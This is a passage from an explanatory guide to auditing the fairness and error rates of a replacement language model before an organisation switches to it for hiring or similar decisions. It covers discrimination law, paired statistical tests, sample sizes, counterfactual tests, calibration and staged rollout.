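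An employer that passes the four-fifths rule can still be at legal risk. Courts also ask whether a gap could be due to chance, and often treat a difference of more than two or three standard deviations as significant. The gap between 35% and 30% in this example is about 3.2 standard deviations, so a claimant could complete the first step whichever model the employer used, even though both models pass the rule.

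Error rates become relevant at the second step, where an employer has to show that its screening is related to the job. A model that rejects a third of the qualified people in one group is harder to defend than one that rejects a fifth. But if selection rates are equal, a claim normally fails before this step, however badly the model ranks one group's applicants.

### Is the original model a less discriminatory alternative?

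Claimants often struggle with the third step because they have to propose an alternative and show that it would work. A change of model could make this easier. The employer has already used the original model for the same job, and its price and accuracy are known. If it selected applicants from the two groups at more similar rates, the claimant can argue that the employer gave up a fairer practice to save money. For an employer with 10,000 applicants a year, that saving could be less than $100.

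Cost is still a possible defence. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices wrote that cost is relevant to whether an alternative serves the employer equally well. A job platform that saves nearly a million dollars a year has a better case than the small employer. Neither could rely on cost alone if the saving were trivial compared with its hiring budget.

Proof may be a bigger obstacle, because the claimant needs both models' decisions on the same applicants and the vendor may have retired the original. An employer could then say that the alternative no longer exists, or that nobody asked it before the switch to keep using the original. Records saved from the original model would help the claimant, so a careless employer has a reason not to keep any, though a cautious one would have reason to test before switching.

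The difference between the two models' selection rates also has to be real, and with a model as variable as GPT-6 Luna, a small difference could disappear in the next run. If the replacement makes more errors but selects both groups at the same rates as before, the original is more accurate but not less discriminatory in Title VII's sense.

The argument is therefore strongest when the original model clearly selected groups more equally, was still available and cost little more. It can also be used against an employer that refuses to switch to a cheaper model that is equally accurate and selects groups more equally, since the employer can hardly cite cost as a reason to keep the expensive one.

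### Separate thresholds for different groups

Title VII bars employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to correct a model's errors. An employer that finds a disparity on such a test therefore cannot lower the pass mark for the affected group. A CV score that decides who gets an interview probably counts as an employment test. In the EU, separate pass marks would normally be direct discrimination, with narrow exceptions for positive action.

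An employer that compares two models before switching has more legal freedom to choose the fairer one than an employer that discovers bias after rejecting people. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black candidates. But the court also said that employers may consider, before they use a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

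The ban applies to people's own test results, so it does not cover a moderation system like Surana's, which set thresholds according to the group a comment mentioned.

### Who is responsible when the vendor changes the model

In the United States, the employer remains responsible for how it selects people, even if a vendor replaced the model without telling the employer. The vendor may be liable as well. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens applicants, a federal court in California ruled in 2024 that the claimant could sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used it. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether the software discriminated. California's employment regulations also treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as its agent.

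A contract cannot always shift the risk to the other party, because Colorado's new law voids clauses that protect a party from the consequences of its own discrimination, as Holland & Knight explain. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, and liability depends on the system's intended use, according to a summary published by Mondaq. A vendor would therefore probably face more legal risk if it sold a model for hiring than if an employer used the vendor's general chatbot for hiring against instructions.

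The AI Act assigns most duties to the "provider", usually the vendor that sells the system under its own name, rather than to the "deployer", the organisation that uses it, such as an employer. A vendor that substitutes a cheaper model has to decide whether the change is substantial and carry out any new assessment. An employer that substantially modifies the system itself, for example by replacing the vendor's model with a compressed open-weight one, becomes the provider and takes on those duties. Schnurr explains that an employer also becomes a provider if it builds a CV screener from a general-purpose chatbot.

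Under the 2026 regulation, the original vendor must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses of its system. Companies that supply a model for use inside a high-risk system must also agree in writing on what information and access they will provide. Regulators can fine companies that break these rules.

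Hosts sometimes alter models without announcing it, so an employer may not know there is a change to test. The employer can reduce this risk by negotiating a contract that fixes the model version and requires the host to give notice of any replacement or change in precision and to keep the original available long enough to compare the two.

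## What should an audit check before the switch?

An audit should run the original and replacement models on the same real cases and count, for each group, how many decisions change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. The organisation should approve the switch only if the results rule out a rise in any group's error rate beyond a limit set in advance. Published bias benchmarks can expose a bad replacement with little effort, but a good score on them does not show that a model is safe for a particular use.

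The organisation should write down its limits before it runs either model, because a team that already knows the saving and the error rates will be tempted to pick a limit that the replacement meets.

### Step 1: fix the exact replacement

An audit result applies only to the setup that the auditor tested. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compared compressed models with their originals. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B scored 18% on a set of benchmarks, against 57% for the original. Most of the drop probably came from a bug in the software that ran the model, because a spot check with different software showed a much smaller loss.

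The auditor should record the model's version, bit width and compression method, the host and its software, the full prompt, the order and names of any answer options, the settings, the rule that turns output into a decision, and the run date. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 papers from the first nine days after Jev's release and drew up a 14-item checklist based on the papers' weaknesses. The checklist includes the exact version and run date because a host can change a model without changing its name.

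The audit should also record any limit on input length. Brom (2026) notes in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that the multilingual version of Laya, the open decision model, reads at most 1,024 tokens and drops the rest without warning. A CV and a job description together can be three times that long. Applicants who write in languages that need more tokens would lose more of their text.

### Step 2: collect real cases

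The audit should use cases from the organisation's own applicants, patients or users, including people the original model turned down. Without them, the audit cannot find qualified people whom both models reject. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, likewise recommends test conditions that reflect practical use as far as possible.

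Past decisions make poor labels because the original model or a biased recruiter may have made them. Two people who know the work should label each case separately, without seeing the past decision or either model's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. If the reviewers often disagree about one group's cases, the audit can't reliably measure small differences in that group's error rate.

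A random sample contains too few members of small groups. To get 280 members of a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, an organisation would have to draw about 2,800 cases. Oversampling avoids this by drawing 280 from each group. The auditor then has to weight the groups by their real shares when calculating overall figures. In the earlier example, the replacement made errors on 8% of group A and 20% of group B. Without weighting, a sample with equal numbers from each would give an overall error rate of 14%, but the true rate is 9.2%. Each common dialect or language also needs its own sample.

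Organisations often don't know which groups people belong to. They can ask applicants to volunteer the information on a separate form that neither the recruiter nor the model sees, although the people who answer may differ from those who don't. They can also guess from names or addresses, but wrong guesses make differences between groups look smaller. If a fifth of the people assigned to group B really belong to group A, an excess loss of 8 points for B shows up as 6.4. Some relevant features, such as language, dialect and text length, are visible in the text. Where none of this is possible, the auditor can still run counterfactual tests and read the cases on which the models disagree.

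### Step 3: run both models several times

An audit should run the original model more than once on the same cases to measure how much its answers vary. Otherwise, an auditor could blame the switch for variation that the original model already had. Kübler and colleagues found that rerunning Llama 3.1 8B changed whether it was right on 1.3% of test questions, compared with 2.7% when they moved it to another type of chip and 12.6% when they used a 4-bit copy.

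Repeating runs does not replace testing more cases. An audit that runs the same 100 CVs seven times still provides evidence about only 100 applicants. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) separates variation between runs, which only more runs can reduce, from variation due to the choice of test cases, which a larger test set reduces. The paper is about repeated training, but the distinction also applies to repeated calls to a finished model.

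If the model will run only once for each applicant, the audit should compare single runs. Taking the majority answer from seven runs would remove noise that real applicants will face. The auditor can instead pair one run of the original model with one run of the replacement, repeat this for the other runs, and report the range of results.

### Step 4: compare errors and flips by group

The basic result for each group is a table of four counts. Suppose the sample contains 280 members of group B.

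| | Replacement right | Replacement wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 232 | 20 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 22 |

The original makes 28 errors (10%) and the replacement makes 42 (15%). McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, asks whether such a difference could be chance. It ignores the 254 cases on which both models are right or both are wrong, and uses only the flips:

test statistic = (newly wrong − newly right)² ÷ (newly wrong + newly right)

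Here the statistic is 14² ÷ 26, or about 7.5, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With few flips, an exact calculation is better. If the models were equally accurate, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 in either direction, called the p-value, would be 0.9%.

An auditor who treated the two error rates as if they came from separate groups of people would get a p-value of about 7% and might miss the problem. Both models find many of the same cases easy or hard, and comparing them case by case removes that shared variation. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring this pairing typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 for compressed language models. They use a one-sided version of the exact test, which can detect only deterioration.

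The audit should report the total number of flips, along with how many decisions became wrong and how many became right. The total matters because flips affect the people whose decisions change, but it doesn't show whether the model got worse. In the same study, one 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B changed 8.7% of scores without losing accuracy. Another version, which kept the original weights but stored some intermediate values in 8 bits, changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points.

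The audit should also report each group's false positives and false negatives separately, because a small rise in a group's overall error rate can hide a much larger rise in wrongful rejections.

### How many cases each group needs

The sample size depends on the change that the audit must be able to detect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a change of the chosen size. With a separate sample for each model, the number of cases per model is approximately:

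cases ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. For a rise from 10% to 15%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175 ÷ 0.0025, or about 680 cases per model.

When both models process the same cases, the number is approximately:

cases ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (w + r) ÷ (w − r)²

Here w is the share of cases that become wrong and r is the share that become right. If w is 7% and r is 2%, the error rate again rises from 10% to 15%, but the audit needs only about 280 cases (7.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025).

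The audit needs more cases when the switch flips more decisions between right and wrong. If 12% of cases become wrong and 7% become right, the error rate rises by the same 5 points, but the audit needs about 600 cases. A pilot with 100 cases can give a rough estimate of the flip rate.

These formulas assume that the cases are independent. Twenty applicants for the same job share a job description, so one misread requirement can affect them all. A common adjustment divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per job and ρ is the correlation between errors within a job. If 280 applicants come from 14 jobs and ρ is 0.05, the sample carries as much information as about 144 independent cases. Sampling a few applicants from many jobs is therefore better than sampling many applicants from a few jobs. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops methods for comparing two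 models on such grouped data, including when the new model's main advantage is its lower cost.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small audit can miss serious harm. Suppose an audit includes 60 members of a group, and the switch makes five of their correct decisions wrong and two of their wrong decisions right. The group's error rate rises by 5 points, with a p-value of 0.45. An organisation might report "no significant difference" and proceed, even though the 95% confidence interval, the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 14. If the switch truly made 7% of decisions newly wrong and 2% newly right, as in the sample-size example, an audit of this size would detect the change only about a quarter of the time.

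This kind of test also rewards carelessness, since the fewer cases an organisation checks, the less likely it is to find a problem. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the replacement is worse by at least a set margin, and the data have to rule this out. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives a short recipe, which can be adapted to error rates as follows:

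1. Before the test, set the largest rise in the error rate that would be acceptable.
2. Calculate the 95% confidence interval for the change.
3. Accept the replacement only if the whole interval is below the margin.

For the 280 members of group B, the error rate rose by 5 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 8.5. With a margin of 3 points, the replacement fails. An interval from 0.2 to 0.8 would pass, even though the rise would be statistically significant, because the organisation had already decided to tolerate a rise of that size.

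The smaller the margin, the more cases the audit needs. If the models are equally accurate and disagree on 9% of cases, an audit with an 80% chance of passing needs about 280 cases for a margin of 5 percentage points, 780 for 3 points and 1,760 for 2 points.

No formula can determine the right margin for additional errors, but it helps to express the margin as a number of people. For a group with 1,000 applicants a year, a 3-point margin allows up to 30 more wrong decisions annually. A hospital might accept a 3-point increase in patients rated slightly too urgent, but a far smaller increase in patients rated not urgent enough. People who do not benefit from the savings, including representatives of the affected groups, should have a say in setting the margin.

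Brom used non-inferiority tests to find how many labelled examples Laya needed in further training to match Jev. Laya needed between 250 and 8,000, depending on the task, and on one task no number he tried was enough. A general claim that one decision model is "as good as" another would have hidden these differences.

### Testing many groups

An audit that tests 20 groups at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each group would need a p-value below 0.25% to be flagged. This prevents most false alarms but also makes real harm easier to miss.

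The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Hua and colleagues and Ul Haq and colleagues used, is less strict than Bonferroni. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups it flags. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first of m values with 5% × 1 ÷ m, the second with 5% × 2 ÷ m, and so on. The procedure flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. With p-values of 0.4%, 1.8%, 3%, 20% and 60%, it flags three groups, whereas Bonferroni flags one.

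Combining all groups in one test avoids the problem of multiple tests but can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a random sample of 1,000 applicants contains 900 from group A, with 30 newly wrong and 30 newly right decisions, and 100 from group B, with 10 newly wrong and two newly right. The totals are 40 and 32, which is not a significant difference, but B's error rate has risen by 8 points. Kübler and colleagues propose a "max drop" test for this situation. They designed it for comparing several benchmarks, but it works for groups too. For each group, the auditor calculates:

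z = (newly wrong − newly right) ÷ √(newly wrong + newly right)

B has the largest value, 2.3. The auditor then simulates coin tosses for every flip to see how often chance alone would produce a value that large in any group. In this example, chance would do so about 3% of the time.

An audit that requires every group to pass its own non-inferiority test needs no correction for multiple testing. With a 95% interval, a replacement that harms one group beyond the margin has at most about a 2.5% chance of passing, however many groups there are. But a harmless replacement is more likely to fail as groups are added. If it has an 80% chance of passing for each of ten groups and the results are independent, it has only an 11% chance of passing for all ten. Raising that to 80% takes about twice as many cases per group.

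### Step 5: run counterfactual tests

Counterfactual tests need no labels and can cover groups with few real members. The auditor changes a demographic cue in the texts, gives the same texts to both models, and checks whether the change affects the replacement's decisions more than the original's. The auditor should also compare the effect with the noise floor.

An audit should compare two altered versions of a text with each other, rather than comparing one altered version with the original. Ul Haq and colleagues found that adding a typical man's name lowered an applicant's rank with Jev by 0.37 places on average, while adding a woman's name lowered it by 0.12. Part of each drop may come from the extra line itself, so the difference between them, 0.25 places, is the better estimate of the gender effect.

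The audit should also use many names for each group. That study used only two per group for most comparisons, and it warns that names can also suggest age, class or nationality. The audit should include subtler cues too, such as dialect, hobbies and career gaps, because models sometimes ignore a stated race but react to the way someone writes.

An audit of a decision model should separately test the wording of the options. One study that Tang and Zheng reviewed swapped the names "yes" and "no" but kept their definitions in the original positions. Jev's AUC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, fell from 0.815 to 0.581. Only one of the 27 papers that evaluated a model included such a test. In hiring, an auditor could replace "suitable" and "unsuitable" with neutral names and check whether decisions change.

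### Step 6: recheck calibration and thresholds

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. One common measure sorts answers into bands of similar confidence and calculates:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

The auditor should check calibration for each group as well as overall. Suppose answers given with 80% confidence are right 82% of the time for group A and 62% for group B, and A makes up 90% of cases. Overall accuracy in that band is 80%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated there, but an organisation that trusts these answers will be wrong in 38% of B's cases and 18% of A's.

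A replacement can also rank cases well and still give misleading probabilities. In a study of road-crash reports that Tang and Zheng reviewed, Jev's probabilities implied that 4.8% of the answers were positive, while human reviewers found 2.7%. Adjusting the probabilities using separate data cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

The threshold chosen for the old model may be wrong for the new one. The organisation should choose a new threshold using one set of cases and test it on another, because a threshold tends to look better on the data used to choose it.

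Thresholds for skipping human review need extra caution. Brom tested thresholds meant to guarantee a target accuracy among answers accepted without review. Choosing the threshold by observed accuracy failed to meet the target reliably in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method called Learn then Test, which requires statistical evidence that the accuracy is high enough, met it reliably in all 190. The difference is largest in small samples. If 190 of 200 accepted answers are right, the observed accuracy is 95%, but the data support only the claim that true accuracy is at least about 92%, with 95% confidence.

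Even the stricter method depends on test cases that resemble later ones. On newly collected data, it did not meet its guarantee in two of six cases. A threshold that Brom set for Jev in English, with a guaranteed accuracy of 95%, worked in only 8 of 51 other language and country combinations, and ordinary typing errors could also make it fail. Although these tests used short commands rather than applications or symptoms, they are a strong reason to include misspelt texts and every major language in the audit.

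### Step 7: test the whole system

A model's output may be only one part of the decision. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, had five small models summarise 250 invented CVs, each in versions with typical White, Black, Asian and Hispanic names. A standard measure of summary quality differed by no more than 0.02 between groups for any model, so all five looked fair.

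The researchers then had another language model play a hiring manager who read only the summaries. With summaries from Llama 2 7B, the simulated manager chose White candidates about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones, although the CVs were identical. With summaries from Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, the largest gap was under 2 points. Llama had scored slightly higher on quality, so a buyer relying on that score would have chosen the less fair model. A simulated manager may not behave like a real one, but the experiment shows why an audit should measure final decisions.

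An audit can test how the replacement model affects reviewers' decisions by giving real reviewers the same cases and randomly assigning some to see the original model's output and others the replacement's. The auditor then compares the final error rates by group and records how often reviewers overrule each model. Reviewers who have learned to trust the original may not notice that the replacement makes different mistakes. The auditor should also measure how many more cases the replacement sends for review and check whether there are enough staff to handle them.

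A second model may not be an independent check. In another study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, large language models judged a sample of Jev's most confident errors, and 96% of their verdicts matched Jev's wrong answer.

### Step 8: decide, release in stages and keep a way back

By this point the decision should mostly be a matter of checking results against the limits. The values below are illustrations, not standards.

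| Measure | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Overall error rate | Rises by less than 1 point |
| Error rate in each group | Rises by less than 3 points |
| False negative rate in each group | Rises by less than 3 points |
| Effect of a demographic cue | At most 1 point larger than with the original |
| Accuracy of answers accepted without review | At least 95% in every group |

For each row, the whole confidence interval should fall within the limit. If part of it falls outside, the organisation can collect more cases, try a less compressed version or keep the original. Changing the limit after seeing the result would defeat its purpose.

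A replacement that passes can first run in the background on live cases while the original still makes the decisions. This adds paired cases without putting anyone at risk. Next, the replacement can decide a small, randomly chosen share of cases, perhaps 5%, and then gradually more. The organisation should specify in advance what would stop the release, such as a rise in successful appeals from one group. It should also keep the original model available and save the texts from the release period so that it can reassess people if a problem emerges.

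Monitoring has to continue because applicants, patients and hosts change. NIST, the US standards agency, published a report in March 2026 on the challenges of monitoring AI systems in use. Monitoring can be slow. If a group supplies 20 cases a week, collecting 280 takes 14 weeks, so monitoring cannot replace an audit before the switch. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes a method that could give an early warning. The method estimates how likely each of a model's answers is to be right, then uses a non-inferiority test to compare the estimated accuracy on a user's data with that on the original test data. The estimates have to be well calibrated, which is hardest to ensure for groups with little data.

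Small increases in error can add up over repeated switches. Five replacements could each raise a group's error rate by 2 percentage points, which is within a 3-point limit, and together raise it by 10. The audit should compare each new model with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor. Saved answers from the first model are enough for this, as long as the organisation keeps the same test cases.

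### What published benchmarks can show

Benchmarks are useful for screening because they cost little to run, can reveal a broken model in an afternoon, and can expose stereotypes that nobody thought to look for. If a replacement model gives twice as many stereotyped answers as the original, the organisation has good reason to investigate before paying for labels.

A good result is weaker evidence, partly because some tests are too easy to reveal differences between models. Tang and Zheng cite a comparison in which both models passed all 63 checks, but a model that does so could still have an error rate of almost 5%. A test can also be insensitive to the switch. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the models were nearly certain of their answers to SocialStigmaQA, a set of questions about stigmatised groups, and fewer than 1% of those answers changed after quantization.

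A published bias score for the full model is poor evidence about the compressed version that a customer will run. Hua and colleagues ranked models by bias on one set of conversations before and after rounding to 4 bits. Qwen 2.5 3B moved from fifth place to first, while Llama 3.2 1B fell from second to fourth.

Small choices by the tester can also reverse a result. Zollo and colleagues used seven language models to write prompts designed to provoke offensive statements about women, then tried the prompts on four chatbots. Llama 3 8B looked the least fair overall, but the fairest on the prompts written by Mistral 7B. A vendor could, deliberately or not, pick the test that makes its model look fairer.

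Official guidance acknowledges some of these limits. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of voluntary advice for organisations that develop, use or test AI. It notes that benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. A related NIST report, AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. An employer needs to know the second, which is always less certain. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. But it mainly covers tests of ability, and excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

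The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other groups argue in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that existing benchmarks cannot detect the kinds of discrimination that AI can cause in regulated fields. They ask for results broken down by protected group, human review, and monitoring after release. When the alliance tested models that recommend homes, people who read the raw answers found invented facts and faulty prompts that automatic scoring had missed. An auditor should likewise read a sample of answers, starting with the flips.

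### When the audit costs more than the switch saves

For a small employer, this objection is often correct. Suppose an audit covers 280 people from each of five groups, or 1,400 in total, and runs GPT-6.1 Sol and Jev seven times each on every case. The calls cost about $94, which is as much as an employer with 10,000 applicants would save in a year by switching. Labeling the cases costs another $4,200 if two reviewers each spend three minutes on every case at $30 an hour.

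The auditor can reduce this cost by labelling only the flips, which are the cases on which the two models disagree. Cases on which both models make the same yes-or-no decision don't affect the difference between their error rates, so they don't need labels. If the models disagree on 9% of cases, reviewers label 126 instead of 1,400, and the bill falls to about $380. Reviewers should also see some cases on which the models agree, so that they don't know which ones are in dispute. This method measures the change in the error rate but not the error rate itself, and measuring false negative rates still requires labels for a random sample of the cases on which the models agree.

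Kübler and colleagues suggest another way to reduce testing: drop cases that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on about 12,000 exam questions and found that it was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of them. Removing those questions nearly halved the test and kept most of the flips that appeared in two compressed versions. An auditor who does this for people's applications has to weight the results afterwards, or the error rates will describe only the difficult cases.

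A platform with 100 million applicants could save more than $900,000 a year by switching, so it can't seriously object to the cost of an audit. If an audit would cost a small employer more than switching would save, that is a reason not to switch. A vendor could spread the cost over many customers, but each customer would still need to check that its own applicants resemble those in the vendor's test. An employer whose provider is about to retire the original model has less choice about switching, but it can at least run both models on a few hundred past cases and read every case where their decisions differ.

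### When a group is too small to test

Some groups will never supply 280 cases, and no statistical method can fully make up for this. But a small sample can still be useful. If the replacement makes no new errors in 60 cases, we can be 95% confident that its rate of new errors in the wider group is below 5%. A replacement that rarely disagrees with the original can therefore pass with fewer cases than one that changes many decisions. A small sample can also reveal severe harm, such as when the replacement makes 12 new errors and corrects none of the original's.

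To get more cases from small groups, several hospitals or employers can pool their data, or one organisation can collect cases over a longer period. Mixed models, the statistical technique that NIST uses in AI 800-3, can make estimates for small groups less erratic by combining information from related groups. But this also pulls the estimates towards the average, which could hide the harm the audit is meant to detect. Merging several small groups into one category could hide it too.

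If there is still too little data on a group, the audit should list that group as untested instead of reporting that it found no difference. The organisation can then keep using the original model or a person for the kinds of text involved, such as all messages in a particular language. If it cannot separate those cases from the rest, it has to decide whether the saving justifies a risk it could not measure.
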